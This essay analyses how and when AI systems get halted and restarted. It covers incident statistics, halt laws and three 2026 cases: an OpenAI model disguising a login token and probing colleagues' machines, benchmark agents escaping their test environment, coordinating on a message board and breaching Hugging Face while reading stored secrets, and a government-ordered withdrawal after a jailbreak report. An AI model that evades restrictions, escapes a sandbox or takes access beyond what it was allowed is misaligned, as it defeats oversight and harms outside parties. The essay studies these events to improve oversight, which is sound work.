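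- **Failure to decide.** A pilot continues an unstable landing approach when the rules require another attempt. Only about 3% of unstable approaches end in the required second attempt.

An improved off switch would help with the oven but not with the pilot, who already has a way to stop and doesn't use it. The list is useful for checking a plan, but most of its cases are invented, so it doesn't show which failures are common.

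### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study of a public database of AI harms gives some idea of how often such failures occur. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the incidents using the same written rules. They recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements with rules fixed in advance and decided many of the difficult cases himself. After he removed incidents in which AI played only a minor part, 1,213 remained.

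Something stopped the system in 241 of them:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A built-in technical cutoff | 32 |

In the other 972 incidents, about 80%, the system was not stopped. In 340 of these, somebody could have stopped it but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but according to Perez's data, legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technology was missing in 126.

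The missing element depended on the kind of harm. Authority was missing in 92% of the economic cases and 83% of the informational ones, but in only 20% of the physical ones, where the technology was usually missing. The technology was also missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving agentic systems.

The 80% figure includes incidents in which people withdrew the system only after the harm was complete, so it doesn't show how often people ignored an off switch. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping centre ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The centre withdrew its robots within days, but the study records no stop. The database also leaves out many successful halts, because a harm that somebody quietly prevents is less likely to reach the news.

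The finding that authority was usually missing depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms, as he acknowledges. Under the rules given to the two models, such content counted as a legal gap, and both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those cases counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%. The finding is also less certain because the models agreed on feasibility in only 60% of cases before Perez resolved their differences.

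The results for agentic systems are weak evidence about today's software agents. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. The category also includes technology that didn't exist at the time, such as a sensor that would have prevented a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. Counting such technology helps explain why the study found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. The study supports building halts into physical systems more strongly than it supports any claim about what would have stopped a coding agent.

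### Planning and rehearsing a halt

On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to make sure they can halt an AI agent's activity immediately, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that this includes restricting the agent's network access and its communication with the servers behind the model. The NCSC also wants a named person to be responsible for each agent's operation.

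This advice is sound because it covers more than one point in the system and doesn't rely on the model to obey. It is less helpful about when to act. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" if an agent behaves unexpectedly, but a useful agent will often do something unexpected. The advice is interim, and Turner says in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that more formal guidance will follow.

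Earlier NCSC guidance asked organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Naming someone isn't enough, though, because that person may be asleep, lack the right password or not know about the helper agents. A drill would reveal these problems before an emergency.

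The Boston escalator case is some evidence that preparation helps. After Steven McCluskey's death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press the emergency button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody used the button within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty minutes in McCluskey's case. One rescue is weak evidence, since different riders might have acted quickly anyway. But the button was there both times, so a lack of equipment can't explain the earlier delay.

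A company could run a drill for the payment agent with a dummy bank account. The organiser would plant a forged invoice, start some helpers without telling the person on duty how many, and then raise the alarm. The company should measure how long it takes to block the last payment, how many payments nobody can account for, and whether the logs survive. It should also hold some drills at night and include a fake halt order to see whether staff check who sent it.

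Measuring how long a halt takes matters because the delay adds to the detection time. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 30 more actions if stopping it takes five minutes. In the earlier example of adding up evidence, detection took 92 actions on average, so this delay would increase the total by about a third. Buying a better monitor may be a poor investment if staff then need ten minutes to find the password for stopping the agent.

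### Who should hold the authority

The operator (the company using the agent) can usually act fastest. It also knows what the agent is supposed to do, so its staff can tell that a payment is fraudulent when the model's developer can't. The developer knows more about the model's weaknesses and can see the same fault across many customers. A government agency knows less about the agent's task or the model's weaknesses, at least until somebody reports a problem, but it can order companies to act when they refuse or can't agree.

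Each also has different reasons to halt too little or too much. In the earlier one-hour rule, a sound system produced 10 units an hour and an unsound one caused an average loss of 100, so the system should run only while the probability that it is unsound, p, is below about 9%. That assumes the person deciding cares about all the gains and losses. If someone counts a share g of the gains and a share b of the losses, the limit becomes

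p = g / (g + 10b)

| Who decides | g | b | Lets the system run while p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everything | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| A company that keeps the gains and pays a tenth of the damage | 1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| An official who gets all the blame and a tenth of the credit | 0.1 | 1 | 1% |

The shares are invented, but they show how two well-informed people could disagree completely about the same system, and why one company might behave differently in different cases. An operator has good reason to halt the payment agent quickly if its own money is at risk, but less reason if strangers would bear the losses. A developer loses little by interrupting one customer's run and a great deal by withdrawing a popular model, so it may interrupt runs too readily and withdraw models too late.

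Governments sometimes halt a technology too late and sometimes too broadly. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019 and Europe's regulator did so on 12 March. The US regulator, whose country had the most to lose commercially, acted on 13 March, last among the main aviation authorities. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the United States suspended deepwater drilling for six months, but a court blocked the order because it treated every rig as equally dangerous. The government replaced it with another to the same effect. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

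Refineries offer a useful model for dividing authority within a company. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown for safety reasons and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. A company using agents could let anyone request a pause and let the person on duty impose one without asking a manager. That person must be able to carry out the halt and shouldn't be punished for a reasonable halt that turns out to be unnecessary. Otherwise they become what the researchers Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the blame without having control.

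The best division of authority lets the operator pause its own runs at once and has the developer act on faults that affect many customers. The state should step in when the danger spreads beyond one company or a company won't act. Perez would give an agency emergency power over cloud providers and other infrastructure, with written reasons, a short time limit and prompt review. Those limits matter because an official who loses little from a halt has little reason to end it.

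Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that the government could use a power to order a halt quickly enough. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies may do only what the rules require instead of competing on safety. His point about speed is a good reason not to make the state the first to respond, but a weaker argument against requiring companies to have a working halt, since their staff can use it without waiting for an official.

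### What the laws require

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. Three of the seven apply to a system in operation, and the rest mostly deal with suspending a service or its use. The main laws and bills differ in whether they specify when to halt.

| Law or bill | Who acts | Stated trigger for halting | Status in early October 2026 |
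|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing a high-risk system | None | Adopted but not yet applicable |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The organisation using a high-risk system | Reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk | Adopted but not yet applicable |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of a central government agency | A need to prevent imminent harm to life or body | In force |
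| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident | In force |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" | With a House subcommittee |
| California's PAUSE Act, on companion chatbots | The chatbot's operator | A user's second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours | Not enacted |

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in a stop button or something similar, but doesn't specify when anyone should press it. Article 26(5) requires the organisation using the system to suspend use under certain conditions, but that organisation decides whether the conditions are met, relying on the provider's instructions. No public authority can press the button itself. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the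 EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. These companies would have to be able to refuse new requests, block users, disable particular capabilities or shut the model down. Homeland Security could order any of these measures in proportion to the danger, and the company would carry out the order. The maximum fine for defying an emergency order would be $20 million a day, according to the magazine *Reason*.

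One of the bill's triggers for a halt is unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, by which time a halt is clearly late. Another is a system pursuing a goal its developer never intended, which could include a harmless mistake. Sabotaging a shutdown instruction is a better trigger because it is specific and can happen before any lasting damage.

A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the request was pending. Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming. But it would require the company to preserve the model and its operating records, which would help people investigate what happened and decide whether to restart the model.

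Other American measures leave more of the decision to companies. California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain critical incidents, including when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, but it gives nobody the power to halt the model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to have a shutdown capability, state in advance when they would use it, and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers controls and audits but not halting. The US government used export controls to force a halt in June 2026, leading Anthropic to withdraw two models.

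OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms, described earlier, is clearer than any of these laws in one respect, because it makes uncertainty a reason to halt. But the rule covers only activity that OpenAI monitors, and the company can change it without asking anyone.

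## Three halts of 2026 and how they ended

In mid-2026, OpenAI paused its own staff's access to a long-running model, OpenAI and Hugging Face each stopped agents that had escaped from a security test, and Anthropic withdrew two models after a government order. None of these halts was based on a law written for AI. The people involved had to decide for themselves when to stop, how much to stop and what would justify restarting.

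### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

The model in the NanoGPT case could work alone for very long periods. Around May, OpenAI announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Only a limited group of staff could use the model, and OpenAI monitored what it did.

In several incidents the model worked around restrictions, for instance by disguising the login token, and OpenAI paused access. The company hasn't said who made the decision, how long the pause lasted or what work it interrupted. It had restored access several weeks before it published its account on 20 July. OpenAI kept the model, so the main loss was probably time, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

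OpenAI used the pause to change both the model and the software around it. It turned the incidents into new tests and found that improving the model's results on them also improved its behavior in real use. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained them to remember better. That training should help when a model breaks a restriction it has forgotten, but it wouldn't have helped with the login token, which the model disguised knowingly.

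For cases like that, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole session. Its earlier controls mostly judged one action at a time, and each step in disguising the token could look acceptable on its own. The new monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit the user has set. If it finds any, it pauses the session and lets the user decide whether to continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see the model's actions and the monitor's interventions.

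The user is a sensible first reviewer because they know what the task requires. But they may let the model run too long, because they want the result and most of the harm may fall on others if the model publishes something it shouldn't. When a session has crossed a boundary that protects the whole company, someone other than the user should decide whether it continues.

Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model logged in to other machines its user controlled and tried to reach colleagues' machines, without a good reason. In another, it issued a command to end every program it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out.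 The command did no damage, which fits the low rating, but the monitor missed the attempt, and a similar command might work next time.

Replaying the original failure is a good test for a restart, but OpenAI acknowledges a weakness. The model's behaviour varies, and the company couldn't recreate every situation exactly, so the model didn't always attempt the same thing again. A replay in which the model behaves well doesn't show whether the monitor would have caught the bad action. OpenAI also gives no counts, so "considerably more" could mean that the safeguards caught 10 bad actions out of 20 instead of 2, or 19 instead of 12.

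OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention since access returned, but it doesn't report how much staff used the model, which makes it hard to judge how reassuring that is. Even 300 sessions without an incident would be consistent with a true rate of about 1 incident in 100 sessions. The company has also adjusted the safeguards since the replay to interrupt people less often, so the safeguards now in use differ from those it tested. Repeating the replay after each adjustment would show whether the monitor still catches the original failures.

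### The security test that resumed too soon

ExploitGym is a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on this benchmark left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Most of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI describes its decisions in *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR produced with Redwood Research. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed records of about 1,300 agents, relying heavily on AI to read them. They didn't examine OpenAI's response to the incident, so the evidence about who decided what comes mainly from OpenAI.

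| Date | What staff knew | What they did | What they learned later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were using an internal software service to exchange messages and move through the network | OpenAI's on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't required | Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before |
| 5–6 July | The service had failed, and agents had administrator access | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' logins, paused a number of tests and rebuilt the service | The messages between agents mattered more than the leaders of the response realised |
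| 7 July | The known routes out were closed | OpenAI resumed the tests | The service had another flaw |
| 13 July | Hugging Face knew of an intrusion but not its source | Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access | The intruders were OpenAI's agents |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced the intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | OpenAI's own agents were responsible |
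| 19–20 July | An alert showed unusual account activity, which staff then linked to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the runs and blocked the test | A related model was still running and stayed on until 29 July |

A month before the 27 June alert, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI now says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

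The decision on 27 June looks doubtful even without hindsight. Staff knew that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating and moving through the network, in a test with some safeguards deliberately turned off. OpenAI could have stopped the benchmark and run it again later, so stopping unnecessarily would have wasted some computing time and a few days. The best defence of the decision is that agents told to hack something will set off security alarms even when they work as intended. Before the test started, OpenAI could have listed the systems the agents were allowed to access and made contact with any other system a reason to pause.

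On 5 July staff knew much more, and this time they acted, but they concentrated on repairing the software service. The people who investigated the June alert had already identified the message board, yet the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about it or see why it mattered. So OpenAI approved the restart before important evidence had reached everyone who needed it.

The pause lasted about two days. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, which suggested that the repair worked. Researchers then started experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. The earliest runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet again at 00:06, about three hours later, through a flaw nobody at the company had known about.

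OpenAI had closed a route without removing the agents' reasons for looking for one. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks may be impossible, and OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from that unsolved set. The research model had also trained while its agents could use an earlier board and reach the internet. Wiping the board on 6 July deleted the old messages but couldn't remove habits the model had learned in training.

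Removing the unsolved tasks before the restart would probably have reduced the pressure to cheat. It would also have made the benchmark less useful, because tasks that no earlier model could solve are a good way to recognise a more capable model. A compromise would have been to run those tasks separately, with fewer agents and closer monitoring.

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process ended them but doesn't know what it was. Activity had already fallen a good deal when Hugging Face cut off access the next day, so the cutoff doesn't explain the whole decline.

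Hugging Face could halt the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it, because it controlled the logins they were using. According to METR's records, one of the remaining agents told the others that a login no longer worked, while another assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. The agents had lost their access but were still running, and OpenAI's tests continued. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own systems.

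OpenAI didn't know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The first of these thefts appears in OpenAI's timeline at 14:43, so the company's later rule of pausing after 30 minutes of doubt would probably have prevented it.

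Completing the halt took another ten days. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using the research model's family had been shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family it had since found. A company that runs many versions of a model needs an up-to-date list of them before an emergency, or it can't tell whether a halt is complete.

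Most of the damage from stopping late was outside OpenAI. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its infrastructure and lost the use of the research model, which it encrypted and withdrew even from its own researchers. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company and that other states asked it to preserve documents.

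OpenAI set stricter terms for restarting after July. It approves each kind of work separately, with limits on the environment, the network and the prompts, as well as monitoring and review. ExploitGym stayed off, and even lower-risk security tests needed their own clearance. The limits on prompts may matter a great deal, because in a later experiment the instructions and harness from ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. But OpenAI runs so many tests that a hundredfold reduction isn't enough alone, since, as a rough illustration, it would still leave seven attackers where there had been 700.

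### A narrow order that stopped two models for everyone

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyberdefence. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic.

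American users lost access too, although the order didn't mention them. It took effect at once, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by withdrawing both models from everyone. A narrow order can therefore cause a very broad halt if the company has no control that matches the order's terms.

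The administration cited national security. It feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning bypass their safeguards (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The order stemmed from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

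Anthropic complied but objected. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that the bypass was narrow. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt essentially all new releases of leading models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

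The company later tested other models on the same problems. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the company's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the reported bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker might have found next. It also comes from the company that wanted its product back. On 12 June, when the model was three days old, a short pause to investigate would have been easier to defend than the order the government issued.

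The order also went beyond the evidence by cutting off organisations that used Mythos for defence, although the bypass concerned Fable's safeguards. Attackers could keep using other tools in the meantime, which is the same problem as halting a defending agent during an attack. Anthropic says Fable has reached hundreds of millions of people, but neither it nor the government has estimated what those people lost through the interruption.

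On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for over 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, about two and a half weeks after the halt.

During the halt, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. But an attacker with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts. A user who triggers dozens of blocks should be easy to notice, though, and Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so users still lose some of the system's value.

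It is less clear what Anthropic had to show before the government would lift the order. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to do more joint research. But Bove reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, and nobody can test a model against that phrase. Bove also recounts earlier disputes between the administration and Anthropic, including one over military use of the company's models. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell how much the restart depended on the repair and how much on the company's promises.

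Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a common scale for how severe a jailbreak is. Scores would be based on how much new ability the jailbreak provides, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's evidence is right, Amazon's bypass would score low on at least the first of these. Such a scale could help a government decide whether to ask for a repair or order a withdrawal, provided that someone other than the developer does the scoring.

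### What should come before a restart

Three cases can't establish a rule, particularly when much of the evidence comes from the companies involved. The cases are also unusual because they became public; a company that pauses a model for an afternoon, finds nothing wrong and carries on has little reason to write about it. Still, they suggest some conditions that would have improved these decisions and would often be easy to meet.

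The overseer should know why the system misbehaved as well as how. OpenAI's two-day pause in July was too short to find out why, so its repair was too partial. A fixed minimum length wouldn't solve this, because even two months of work on the software service might not have explained why so many agents were looking for a way out. Two days might have been enough if someone had asked that question. When nobody can find the cause, the overseer can still resume the parts of the work that don't depend on it.

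The developer should then test the repair against the original failure, as OpenAI did with its long-running model and Anthropic did with the Amazon bypass. But a capable system may find another way around it, as the agents did within hours of the restart on 7 July. A better test also gives a capable model time to look for new ways around the repair, in an environment where success does no harm. OpenAI says it is developing tools to do this regularly with its own models.

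Even a repair that passes both tests may fail in real use, so the system should be restarted on a small scale, with someone monitoring it. If OpenAI's July experiments involved 50,000 agents, the roughly 1,200 that used the message board made up 2.4% of them, and a trial of 100 agents would have had a 91% chance of including at least one that used it. But agents often joined in because they found others already using the board, so a small group might have behaved better. The trial would therefore have to grow in steps, with a review at each one.

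Anthropic's staged return was less of a test than it appears. The government restored Mythos first, to organisations it trusted, but the new classifier was for Fable. Fable returned to users worldwide on a single day. Releasing it to a small share of ordinary users for a few days first would have revealed more about missed attacks and needless blocks.

Someone also has to be responsible for approving the restart, and that person needs the investigators' evidence. OpenAI plans to specify who can approve a restoration. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and policies and found that none fully specifies when a system may resume. He also points out that rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect staged returns like those of Fable and Mythos.

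Both companies could also have made narrower halts if they had prepared for them. OpenAI is now building tools to stop tests selectively, by type of work, agent or task. A developer in Anthropic's position could prepare to switch off a single risky capability, or to limit a model to customers it has already identified. A government would then have an alternative to cutting off everyone, and the developer could more easily argue for it.

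Monitoring after a restart matters because some repairs will be incomplete. In July, OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days before the alert that led the company to stop them. When one of its models reached the internet in September, the company's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes.
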